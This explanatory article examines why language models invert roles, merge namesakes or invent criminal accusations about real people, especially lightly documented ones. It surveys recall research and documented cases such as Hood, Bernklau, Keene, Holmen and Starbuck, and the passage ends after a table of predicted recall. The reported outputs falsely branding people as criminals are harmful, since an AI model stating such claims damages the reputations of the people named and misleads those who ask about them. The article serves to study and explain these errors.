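# Why language models invert roles and invent damaging claims about little-documented people

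## What are these errors, and how do language models come to state facts about people?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people use them to look up other people. Some of the answers are fluent and specific but false, with nothing in the model's training text or its sources to support them. Researchers call these statements hallucinations or confabulations. Many are trivial, but some accuse a real person of a crime that never happened, or of one that the person reported, witnessed or suffered.

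An invented example shows how these accusations differ. A clerk in a town's housing office notices that her manager is paying a company that does not exist, and she reports him. The local paper names her in two articles, one about the manager's arrest and one about his conviction. Later, a neighbour gives a chatbot her name and asks who she is.

In *invention*, the answer might say that the clerk once went to prison for stealing from a charity, when neither the theft nor the charity existed. In *identity merging*, it might give her a real burglary conviction that belongs to a woman of the same name in another county. In *role inversion*, the answer has the right people and the right event but puts someone in the wrong role. It might get the town, the office and the fraud right, then state that a court convicted the clerk of the fraud. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language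 Models* (Cossio, 2025) recounts a real case of this kind, in which ChatGPT described a mayor, who was a whistleblower, as guilty of bribery.

The differences affect what a person finds when checking the claims. A search for the charity theft finds nothing. A search for the burglary finds a genuine court report under the clerk's own name. A search for the housing fraud finds two newspaper articles that contain her name and the word "convicted", and only someone who reads the articles closely will see whom the court convicted.

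Automatic scoring can also fail when people share a name. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people with Wikipedia pages, gave models passages retrieved for each name, and asked for one biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man in American football. Each claim was true of some Dick Hanley, so the biography scored 100%. When the researchers required all claims presented as being about one person to match a single person's page, scores fell by 8% to 16% for the models that mixed people up. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) found similar merging when models answered questions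 from documents about namesakes. Newer models may well keep namesakes apart better, but FActScore can still rate a merged biography as accurate.

### Prediction, recall and retrieval

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, written P(next token | tokens so far). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without looking up a record of the person it is describing.

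Whatever the model retains about her is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. A sentence about the clerk changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and the same weights are also used for many sentences about other things, so the model has no single entry about her that someone could read, correct or delete. The weights also have limited capacity. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight.

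*Recall from weights* means producing a fact from the model's weights alone. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises how earlier research describes this process. An early layer of the network combines the parts of a name into one internal pattern. Middle layers act somewhat like a lookup table that maps this pattern to facts about the person. A late layer then selects the kind of fact needed to continue the text, such as an employer or a birthplace.

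The same group trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with six facts, and tracked what it learned. The model first learned the general pattern, including which universities and employers occur and how often. Its accuracy then stalled at the best level possible without information about any individual, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people. It learned facts about individuals last, and as it did, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were absent from its training text. The model had 44 million weights and its training text was very regular, so the experiment's timings can't be applied to a commercial model. The experiment does show that a model can learn what biographies look like before it learns which facts belong to which person.

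How often a fact must appear before a model can recall it depends heavily on the prompt. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted made-up biographies into training text between one and 256 times. With 16 copies, a model of 8 billion weights filled in missing details almost perfectly when the prompt already contained most of the biography, but was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the name. The models could also retain one detail of a biography and lose another. Recall was weaker when the same number of copies appeared in a training corpus five times as large, and by the end of training the models had lost biographies that appeared only in the first quarter. Sixteen copies is therefore not a general threshold, because commercial models are larger, which improves recall, but train on far more text, which weakens it. Conditions are still poor for accurate recall about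 the clerk, who appears in only two articles and whose neighbour typed only her name.

All this happens in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Later training uses far smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings, and mainly changes the model's tone, format and readiness to decline. It is a poor way to add facts. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their finished model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in restored only part of the lost accuracy.

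With *retrieval*, the chatbot's software searches the web or a database and places the documents it finds in the model's input, so the answer can draw directly on the clerk's two articles. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that search components also do worse on rare names, so the search may miss those articles. It may also return the burglar's court report instead. Even with the right articles in its input, a model can still confuse people's roles in them.

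The remaining option is *abstention*, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. Some tests include instructions to abstain, such as *Head-to-Tail* (2023), whose prompts tell the model to answer "unsure" if it does not know. Models also abstain without being told to. In some replies recorded in *Remembering Unequally* (2025), Llama 4 Scout responded to a request for a researcher's co-authors by saying that it had no search engine to find them.

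### Who did what to whom

Linguists call the one who performs an action the *agent* and the one it is done to the *patient*. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the examples "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer." The two sentences contain the same five words and differ in meaning only because of word order. Written as relation(agent, patient), the first is saved(lawyer, author) and the second is saved(author, lawyer). The agent does not always come first, however. In "The author was saved by the lawyer," the agent is still the lawyer.

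The clerk's story begins as reported(clerk, manager). Swapping the two people gives reported(manager, clerk), which makes her the suspect without adding or removing a word. Other errors can do the same harm. A model can put the wrong person in the patient's place, turning the court's verdict from convicted(court, manager) into convicted(court, clerk). It can also keep the people in place but change the relation, so that "reported the fraud" becomes "committed the fraud".

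Existing error categories divide these cases differently. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of deliberately falsified texts in four languages, also represents each statement as a relation with its participants. It labels an error "entity" if the relation is right but a participant is wrong, "relation" if the participants are right but the relation is wrong, and "sentence" if the statement matches nothing in the reference text. By these definitions, an error that only swaps the clerk and the manager is an entity error, as is a misspelt employer, while writing "committed" for "reported" is a relation error. The invented theft and the namesake's burglary would both be sentence errors. These categories describe the form of a false statement, whereas invention, merging and inversion describe where its content came from, so error rates for one set of categories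 cannot be used as rates for the other. Role inversion also differs from the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. In that case the model fails to recall the fact but does not swap the roles.

### How researchers estimate how documented a person is

To find out whether such errors mostly affect people like the clerk, researchers need to know how much training text mentions each person. Few companies release their training text, so most studies use a stand-in.

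The most common measure uses Wikipedia, either whether a person has a page or how many views the page gets. Checking for a page puts a minor footballer in the same group as a head of state, and the clerk in the same group as people whom no text has ever mentioned. Page views make finer distinctions, but they measure what readers look up, which may differ from what writers write about. Other studies count what a database holds. *Head-to-Tail* ranks some entities by attention, such as votes on a film site, and others by the number of recorded facts or works. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, page length and the number of recorded facts into one score. For academic subjects, *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) counts scholarly works on a topic. All these sources miss people for whom no one has made an entry.

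Search-engine hit counts cover people without an entry, but they pool everyone who shares a name, and a search engine indexes different text from what a model trained on. Name sharing is a serious problem even in curated data. Li tested how often 140 models could give the research field of 345 computer scientists and name one real paper, system, employer or co-author for each. The success rate rose from 7% for those with under 100 citations to 59% for those with 10,000 or more, so citation counts partly predict whether models recognise someone. But models did about half as well on people with common East Asian names as on people with distinctive names, after controlling for citations. Some researchers with high citation counts whom models hardly ever recognised had been credited with the citations of namesakes in other sciences, because the database had merged their identities.

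The best evidence comes from the few models whose makers publish the training text, mainly the OLMo series and its corpus, Dolma. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names across 7.4 trillion tokens and compared the counts with page views. They sampled 5,000 people from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Over all 400, the rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. Among the 200 least-mentioned people it was 0.003. The 0.82 overstates how well page views track mentions, because the sample left out everyone in the middle, and any measure that separates obscure people from famous ones would do well on it. The 0.003 may be somewhat too low, because people with similarly few mentions are hard to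 rank by any measure. Even so, page views gave no usable ranking of the least-mentioned people, who matter most here. The proxies also disagree with one another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views, mentions in Wikipedia text and links in a database of facts, for entities of many kinds, and found rank correlations between 0.235 and 0.351, so a person who counts as rare in one study could count as moderately well known in another.

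Counting names in the actual training text can also give inaccurate results. A newspaper gives the clerk's full name once and then writes "she" or "the whistleblower". A plain text search misses these later mentions and includes other people with the same name. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled who or what each phrase in English Wikipedia refers to, including pronouns. Retrieval by these labels stayed over 97% accurate as they collected more passages for an entity, while the accuracy of text search fell as low as 27%. They also found that models learn a fact better from passages that name the people or things involved than from passages that refer to them indirectly.

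Many texts can mention a person while few state a particular fact about them. Li found that for obscure institutions and places, models gave names and founding years about equally well, at 30% and 26%. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few of them mention the year it opened. Likewise, the clerk might appear in a hundred staff lists and race results, but only two articles would mention that she reported the fraud.

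These measures place people on a scale that can be divided into three ranges. If the training text never mentions someone, the model has nothing about them to recall from its weights, so any specific answer is an invention, a namesake's history or a lucky guess. For famous people, many texts repeat the main facts in different wordings. In between are *lightly documented* people like the clerk, about whom a model may retain fragments such as a name, a town, a fraud or a conviction. Role inversion from memory requires fragments like these, because a model must retain something about an event to give someone the wrong role in it.

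Most studies of "rare" people cover people who are better documented than the clerk. The 200 least-mentioned people in the sample of Mozafari and colleagues all have Wikidata entries. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) found that about two-thirds of the English-named entities they checked fell in the lowest band, which runs up to 1,000 mentions. Someone with two newspaper articles would be at the very bottom of that band, if she appeared in their database at all.

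### False is not the same as damaging

Nearly all of this research measures whether a statement is true. FActScore gives a biography of twenty claims 95% if one claim is unsupported, whether that claim is the clerk's birthplace or a prison sentence. The labels in *Halluverse-M3* record what kind of error a text contains but not the harm it could cause. Cossio's survey lists defamation separately, under "ethical violations", and repeats a figure from earlier work that such violations make up 6% of hallucination cases. That figure is a share of collected errors, so it depends on how they were collected and doesn't measure how likely an answer about a private person is to defame her.

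Some factual errors harm nobody, such as one of Cossio's examples, that Charles Lindbergh was the first to walk on the moon. A true statement can also be damaging, and a report of the manager's conviction does him a good deal of harm. A finding that models make more mistakes about lightly documented people would therefore not show how many of those mistakes are accusations.

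## Which false accusations have been documented, and whom did they concern?

Reports of language models making false accusations began to appear in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They come from press interviews, complaints to regulators and lawsuits, and many details come from only one side. For instance, when a judge lets a lawsuit continue at an early stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and leaves testing it for later.

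### The right event, the wrong culprit

The mayor in Cossio's example is Brian Hood, who in 2023 led the council of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. He had earlier worked at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by Australia's central bank and at the centre of a bribery scandal covering 1999 to 2004. Hood reported the bribes and was never charged. ChatGPT reversed his role, writing that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023). At that time, ChatGPT normally answered from its weights, without a web search.

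The scandal was real and Hood was connected with it, but the model gave him the role of the people he had reported. He was therefore only partly right when he told the newspaper that the machine had made the story up from scratch. His lawyers also listed a more specific falsehood, that he had authorised payments to an arms dealer to win a contract in Malaysia. Hood said that no source anywhere linked him to anything like that. The model may have invented those payments or moved them to him from someone else in the affair.

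Hood learned of the answers from members of the public. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, describes a letter that Hood's lawyers sent in late March 2023 to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, giving it 28 days to correct the errors. They had not received a reply by early April, and Hood said that he intended to sue.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on criminal trials in and around Tübingen for decades. In 2024, to see how his articles were doing online, he asked Copilot, the Microsoft chatbot built into the search engine Bing, about himself. The answers described him as a convicted sex offender and as a fraudster who preyed on widows. He had committed no such crimes, but he had written about people who had. According to Futurism, the chatbot also gave out his real address and phone number.

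Hood was named in news reports because he took part in the events they described, whereas Bernklau observed the court cases as a reporter, and his name would normally appear on such articles as the author's. Copilot may have mistaken the reporter for the defendant. That explanation fits the accusations well, but it is inferred from Copilot's answers, and nobody outside Microsoft has traced which articles the system retrieved.

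Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint for slander because no real person had made the statements. Microsoft then promised a Bavarian data protection official that it would delete the false content. Bernklau said that the deletion lasted three days, and that Copilot later seemed to block his name altogether. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, wrote in May 2026 that his attempt at legal action had "initially failed".

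In the third case, the model seems to have confused an informant with the man he informed on. James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. He then agreed to work for the FBI inside a prison, gathering evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The authorities expunged Keene's conviction in return. His memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

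Keene sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the court's ruling. Keene alleges that three of these summaries, in May and June 2025, stated that he was serving life in prison without parole. One added that the sentence was for the murders of three women, and another that the prison was in Butner, North Carolina. Keene was free, and no court had convicted him of murder. The searches behind these summaries were only about his net worth and whether he was still alive.

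The sentence matches that of Hall, who is serving life without parole at the federal prison complex in Butner. The murders match neither man's record, since Hall was convicted of kidnapping and never of murder. So the summaries, if Keene quotes them correctly, combined a swap of roles with at least one invented verdict. Role inversion describes the swap better than identity merging does, even though Keene was given another man's sentence, because the two men don't share a name and are connected by a single story in which one informed on the other.

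Each summary linked to a Wikipedia page that, according to the complaint, contained none of the false statements. Google argued that readers could have checked that page, and that a notice warns them that AI Overviews may include mistakes. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected the first argument on 14 September 2026. He reasoned that someone who searches Google for a person's net worth wants facts and has no reason to open the link unless something already seems wrong. He left the second argument for later because the parties dispute whether the warning appeared at all. He allowed Keene's claims over the three life-sentence statements to proceed. He did not allow the claim over a fourth summary, which stated that Keene had a conviction for drug trafficking and was much closer to his real guilty plea.

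Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time. In his amended complaint of 14 October 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner. He alleges that another, in September, gave the correct ten-year sentence but attributed it to a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never faced a weapons charge. Google had not answered the amended complaint as of mid-October.

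### Another person's record, or a verdict that no court gave

Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023. Bing, which by then used ChatGPT, had stated that he received an eighteen-year sentence after pleading guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. With search switched on, it had merged him with the similarly named Jeffrey Battle, who did receive that sentence. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, notes that Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration.

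The origin of the error is less clear in the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a prize-winning Canadian fiddler. He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely listed him as a registered sex offender with several convictions (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). He asked for $1.5 million in damages. Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that he ended the suit on 29 July. No court therefore examined whether the convictions were another man's or invented.

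Two lawsuits from 2026 concern a subtler error. Sergii Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, both stated that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had charged him with fraud and with selling unregistered securities. A court found that he had broken the registration rules, but left the fraud charge undecided because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting the SEC's allegations.

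Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks such cases, discusses the suits in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He notes that Grok attributed the finding of fraud to both the SEC and a court. The SEC did allege fraud, so only the attribution to a court seems wrong. Grok didn't reverse Grybniak's role, but it turned a regulator's accusation into a court's finding. Newspapers make the same mistake, and Volokh points out that ordinary libel suits often depend on it. This error affects people who have faced an allegation, not those who report a crime.

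### Accusations with no event behind them

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father, seems to have had no public role. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer was that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. His sons were alive, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI* (Smith, 2025) reports that the answer also correctly included his home town, Trondheim, and the number of sons he had. Holmen said that even the age gap between the boys was roughly right.

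ChatGPT may not have learned the correct details in its false story about Holmen killing his children from its training data. The BBC's *ChatGPT falsely told man he killed his children* (2025) reports that Holmen had put other questions to the chatbot that day, including his brother's name, and had received several different stories, all wrong. Noyb, the digital rights group that represents him, accepts that the earlier questions may have influenced the answer. Some of the correct details could also be luck, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. ChatGPT did not yet search current news for such questions, so it is unlikely to have taken the story from an article about someone else.

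Noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. European law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and the complaint asks the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the output and adjust the model. A defamation suit might have failed because defamation requires that a third person receive the statement. JD Harriman, an American lawyer whom Smith interviewed, pointed out that ChatGPT had shown the answer only to Holmen.

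In 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT for a list of law professors who had sexually harassed someone, a question that itself called for an accusation. ChatGPT included Jonathan Turley, claimed that he had harassed a student on a trip to Alaska organised by Georgetown University, and cited an article in The Washington Post. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that the accusation is false. Turley teaches at George Washington University, not Georgetown. He has never taken students to Alaska or on any other class trip, no student has accused him of harassment, and the Washington Post article does not exist.

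The same report mentions the cartoonist Ted Rall. ChatGPT wrote that another cartoonist had accused him of plagiarism and that the two had a difficult relationship. Rall says the man is his friend and that nobody has ever accused him of plagiarism. ChatGPT invented a quarrel between two real people, so this case lies somewhere between Turley's and a role inversion. There was no actual dispute in which ChatGPT could have swapped anyone's role.

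Mark Walters, an American radio host, was the first to take a case like this to judgment. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document, and the summary included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court granted summary judgment to the company, deciding the case on the written evidence without a trial.

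The Georgia court's reasons in Walters concern the reader more than the model. According to Durkin's later ruling in Keene's case, which Google had asked him to decide the same way, the journalist had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before and had seen several warnings about errors. During the conversation, ChatGPT had also replied that it could not provide the information he wanted. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the answer as fact. Durkin thought an ordinary Google search was too different for that reasoning to apply. The Walters decision therefore gives little guidance on what would happen if the clerk's neighbour believed what a chatbot wrote.

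In a more recent suit, a Utah man named Murray alleges that Google's AI Overview showed accusations of sex crimes against him. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* explains that, according to Murray, the accusations appear nowhere except in the AI Overview. If he is right, the system invented them rather than summarising false rumours from the web, even though it had search results to work from. The suit moved to a federal court in May 2026.

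### Public figures and businesses

In April 2025, Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its AI that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?* reports that the two sides settled that August on undisclosed terms. In October, Starbuck sued Google in Delaware.

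The opinion by Adams (2026) in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he committed sexual assault, has a criminal record and took part in the Capitol riot. Starbuck says the tools fabricated all 22, along with the sources they gave, and Google does not contend that any are true. A nonexistent former wife appears in statements from two different days, and the claim about the Capitol appears four times. By then, news coverage of his suit against Meta had linked his name to the riot, and Google's systems may have picked up the association from there. If that speculation is right, reporting on a false accusation can help to repeat it.

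Google replied publicly that the suit mostly concerned errors in Bard, an older chatbot, that it had addressed in 2023, as quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Starbuck did complain about Bard in 2023, but all 22 statements on the court's list date from 2025, so Google's reply does not explain them.

Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The decision is little indication of whether Starbuck will win, because Delaware courts require only that success be possible at this stage, and Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Part of the complaint relies on statements by Google's AI. Starbuck alleges that it admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a deliberate political bias. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to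 Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams declined to rule out, before any evidence was in, that an AI tool could examine its own programming. Outside a courtroom, these admissions deserve very little weight, because a model can invent a figure about its own users in the same way that it invents a criminal record for a stranger.

US senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a newspaper column in November 2025 that Gemma, a Google model with downloadable weights, had falsely accused her of crimes. The Daily Upside found no sign of a lawsuit. Serving senators are among the best-documented living people, so plenty of accurate text about someone does not rule out an invented accusation.

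Businesses have also complained of false accusations. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI repeatedly generated a false claim that the state had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Google tried to move the suit to federal court but missed a deadline, and a judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh's running list of such cases.

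In June 2026, the Munich Regional Court in Germany granted two medium-sized publishers a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had wrongly linked them to scams. According to UTS (2026), a user could arrive at this answer by following Google's autocomplete suggestion to add the word "scam" to the company's name. The resulting question leaned towards an accusation, as Volokh's question about law professors did, but here Google had supplied the wording. The court held Google directly responsible for the summaries and found its warning about errors insufficient. ASIS International reports that Google said it would appeal.

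### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the businesses and Rall. Its documentation column is a rough judgement based on each person's public role, because nobody has counted how often these names appear in the models' training text.

| Person, system and year | Type of error | How documented the person was | Web search | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, ChatGPT, 2023 | Role inversion | Mayor; whistleblower in a well-known scandal | No | Lawyers demanded a correction; he announced a suit |
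| Martin Bernklau, Copilot, 2024 | Role inversion | Decades of articles by him, probably few about him | Yes | Prosecutors rejected his complaint; Microsoft's deletion did not last |
| James Keene, Google AI Overviews, 2025–26 | Role inversion with invented details (alleged) | Memoir, television series, Wikipedia page | Yes | Court let most claims proceed, September 2026 |
| Jeffery Battle, Bing, 2023 | Identity merging | Technologist; extent unclear | Yes | Microsoft sought arbitration |
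| Ashley MacIsaac, Google AI Overview, suit filed 2026 | Unclear: merging or invention | Well-known musician | Yes | He ended his suit, July 2026 |
| Sergii Grybniak, Google AI and Grok, suits filed 2026 | Allegation turned into a verdict (alleged) | Court and regulatory documents | Unclear | Suits filed by June 2026 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, ChatGPT, 2024 | Invention with true family details | Private citizen | No | Complaint to the Norwegian regulator, 2025 |
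| Jonathan Turley, ChatGPT, 2023 | Invention | Well-known law professor | No | Publicised the error |
| Mark Walters, ChatGPT, 2023 | Invention | Radio host | Apparently not | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Murray, Google AI Overview, suit in federal court 2026 | Invention (alleged) | Unclear | Yes | Suit moved to federal court, May 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck, Google AI tools, 2025 | Invention (alleged) | Prominent activist | Unclear | Court denied Google's motion to dismiss, July 2026 |
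| Marsha Blackburn, Gemma, 2025 | Invention | US senator | Unclear | Public complaint, no suit reported |

These cases include both answers from memory and answers based on a search, and they concern people at almost every level of fame. Neither prominence nor web access makes such errors impossible. Most of the people listed were public figures of some kind, so a reader counting rows might infer that models mainly accuse well-known people, the opposite of what one would expect if scarce training text were the cause.

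### How a false accusation becomes a known case

Counting rows doesn't work, because an error becomes known only if several things happen. Somebody must first ask a model about the person, and people ask about senators far more often than about clerks. The false answer must then reach someone who recognises it as false. Hood heard about his from constituents, and Keene alleges that his family and friends saw false answers about him. The answer about Turley went to a law professor who was studying libel, and the one about Walters went to a journalist. Both were likelier than most users to check. A clerk whose neighbour believes a false answer about her and says nothing may never find out.

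The person must also be able and willing to complain in public, which means repeating the accusation to a reporter or in a court filing, where new readers will see it. An activist or a politician has an audience that will also hear the denial, but a private person may be better off staying silent.

An invented calculation shows how strongly this can distort the picture. For any group of people, the number of known cases is

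known cases = people × questions per person × false accusations per answer × share of errors that become public.

| | Well-known people | Lightly documented people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Questions about each | 100,000 | 10 |
| False accusations per answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Resulting false accusations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that become public | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
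| Known cases | 100 | 10 |

In this example, a model is a hundred times more likely to accuse a lightly documented person in any one answer, yet well-known people make up ten of every eleven known cases. Other numbers would give other results. Well-known people would also make up most of the known cases if the error rates were equal, so their majority is compatible with both equal rates and a higher rate for lightly documented people.

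American defamation law pushes slightly the other way, because private people and ordinary companies have less to prove than public figures. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Daily Upside's legal experts considered Wolf River Electric's suit especially promising because the company didn't face that requirement. But the lower standard only helps someone who has discovered the statement and can afford to sue. By June 2026 Volokh had counted just nine such suits in US courts. That count can't show how common the errors are, since it leaves out people who never discovered the statement or were unable to sue.

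The known outcomes are also a selective sample. Starbuck's settlement with Meta ended that case without a ruling, and arbitration keeps a dispute out of open court. Nina Brown, a media law scholar at Syracuse University, has predicted that technology companies will try to settle any claim they might lose. If she is right, published judgments will over-represent cases the companies expected to win, and OpenAI's victory over Walters is weak evidence of how strong a typical complaint is.

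The three people in the role inversions, Hood, Bernklau and Keene, all have names that often appear next to crimes, but this doesn't show that such people are at greater risk. Nobody can suffer a role inversion without some connection to the event, so any list of inversions would show the same pattern. To learn whether the connection raises the risk, one would need to know how chatbots describe other whistleblowers, court reporters and informants, including those they describe correctly, and those answers never make the news.

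Most of the accusations also reached the public as a few screenshots or quotations. Starbuck's and Keene's lists suggest that some false statements recur over weeks or months, but neither includes how many times the same question produced a harmless answer. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need that number, and they would have to choose the people before seeing what the model wrote about them.

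## Do models make more errors about people who appear rarely in their training data?

Many groups have measured models' error rates on preset questions. Most of these tests cover facts in general, and a few cover facts about people. The results show that models recall less about people who have little written about them. The tests provide far less evidence about how often models volunteer falsehoods about such people, and almost none about how many of those falsehoods are damaging.

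### From rare facts to rare names

The early studies, as Smith and colleagues summarise them, all found that models are less accurate about rarer subjects. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mentioned its subject. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that models' recall from their weights was reliable only for popular subjects. *Head-to-Tail* found a similar decline in accuracy across a range of models. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023, tested it on biographies, and found higher error rates for rarer people.

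Tests like these usually ask about names taken from Wikipedia or a similar database, which leaves out most private people. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, instead collected names from a million real conversations with chatbots. They removed names with more than one meaning and kept 7,919 names of people, companies, places, programs and other things, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each name. They scored the 118,785 responses in the same way as FActScore, but checked them against pages from a Google search for the name.

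For 13 of the 15 models, the share of claims that were supported was lower for people than for culture, geography, computing or finance. GPT-4o's share was 88% for people and 92% across all names. For Mistral-7B, a small model, the figures were 59% and 75%.

The researchers also compared how eight of the models did on names with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight did worse on names without one. They gave a paragraph one point if every claim was right and none if any claim was wrong or the model declined to answer, so a lower score can mean more false claims or more refusals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the biggest drops but declined only about 3% and 5% of all questions, so false claims probably explain most of their lower scores. The comparison covers every kind of name and doesn't report results for people separately.

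The scoring may exaggerate the gap. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 19% to 27% of the claims marked as unsupported were not mistakes, either because the search had missed the right passage or because the software had misjudged it. Missing passages are more likely for a person with few web pages, so the scoring may count true claims about such a person as errors more often.

A second analysis grouped names by the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to them, and models without web search did worse on the less probable names. This measures rarity reasonably well for software or chemicals but poorly for people, because a private person can have a common name like John Smith.

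### A formula for recall

Smith and colleagues tried to predict how well a model recalls a subject, using the model's size and the amount of text on that subject. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models returned 8,913 references, and an automated service looked up each one.

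A reference's score depends on its title and identifier (25% each), authors (20%), and year and venue (15% each). A correct field counts as +1, a contradicted one as −1 and one that the service can't confirm as 0, while missing fields are left out of the calculation. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier earns 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.45 out of a possible 0.75, or 0.60. The researchers set negative totals to zero, then multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic to get a final figure from 0 to 1, which they call quality.

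The formula is

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

P is the number of weights in the model, in billions, and S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, a stand-in for how much training text covers it. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in P or S counts as one step. α and β set how much each step in size and coverage matters, respectively, and γ shifts the whole curve. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, along a curve that is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends.

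Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models of known size, which use every weight for every token, and found α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. For a model with 70 billion weights and the topic of malaria prevention, which has 13,463 works, the logarithms are 1.845 and 4.129. The sum in brackets is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 4.129 − 5.19 = −0.56, and σ(−0.56) is 0.36. The same calculation gives the other predictions in this table.

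| Topic and number of works | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Malaria prevention (13,463) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

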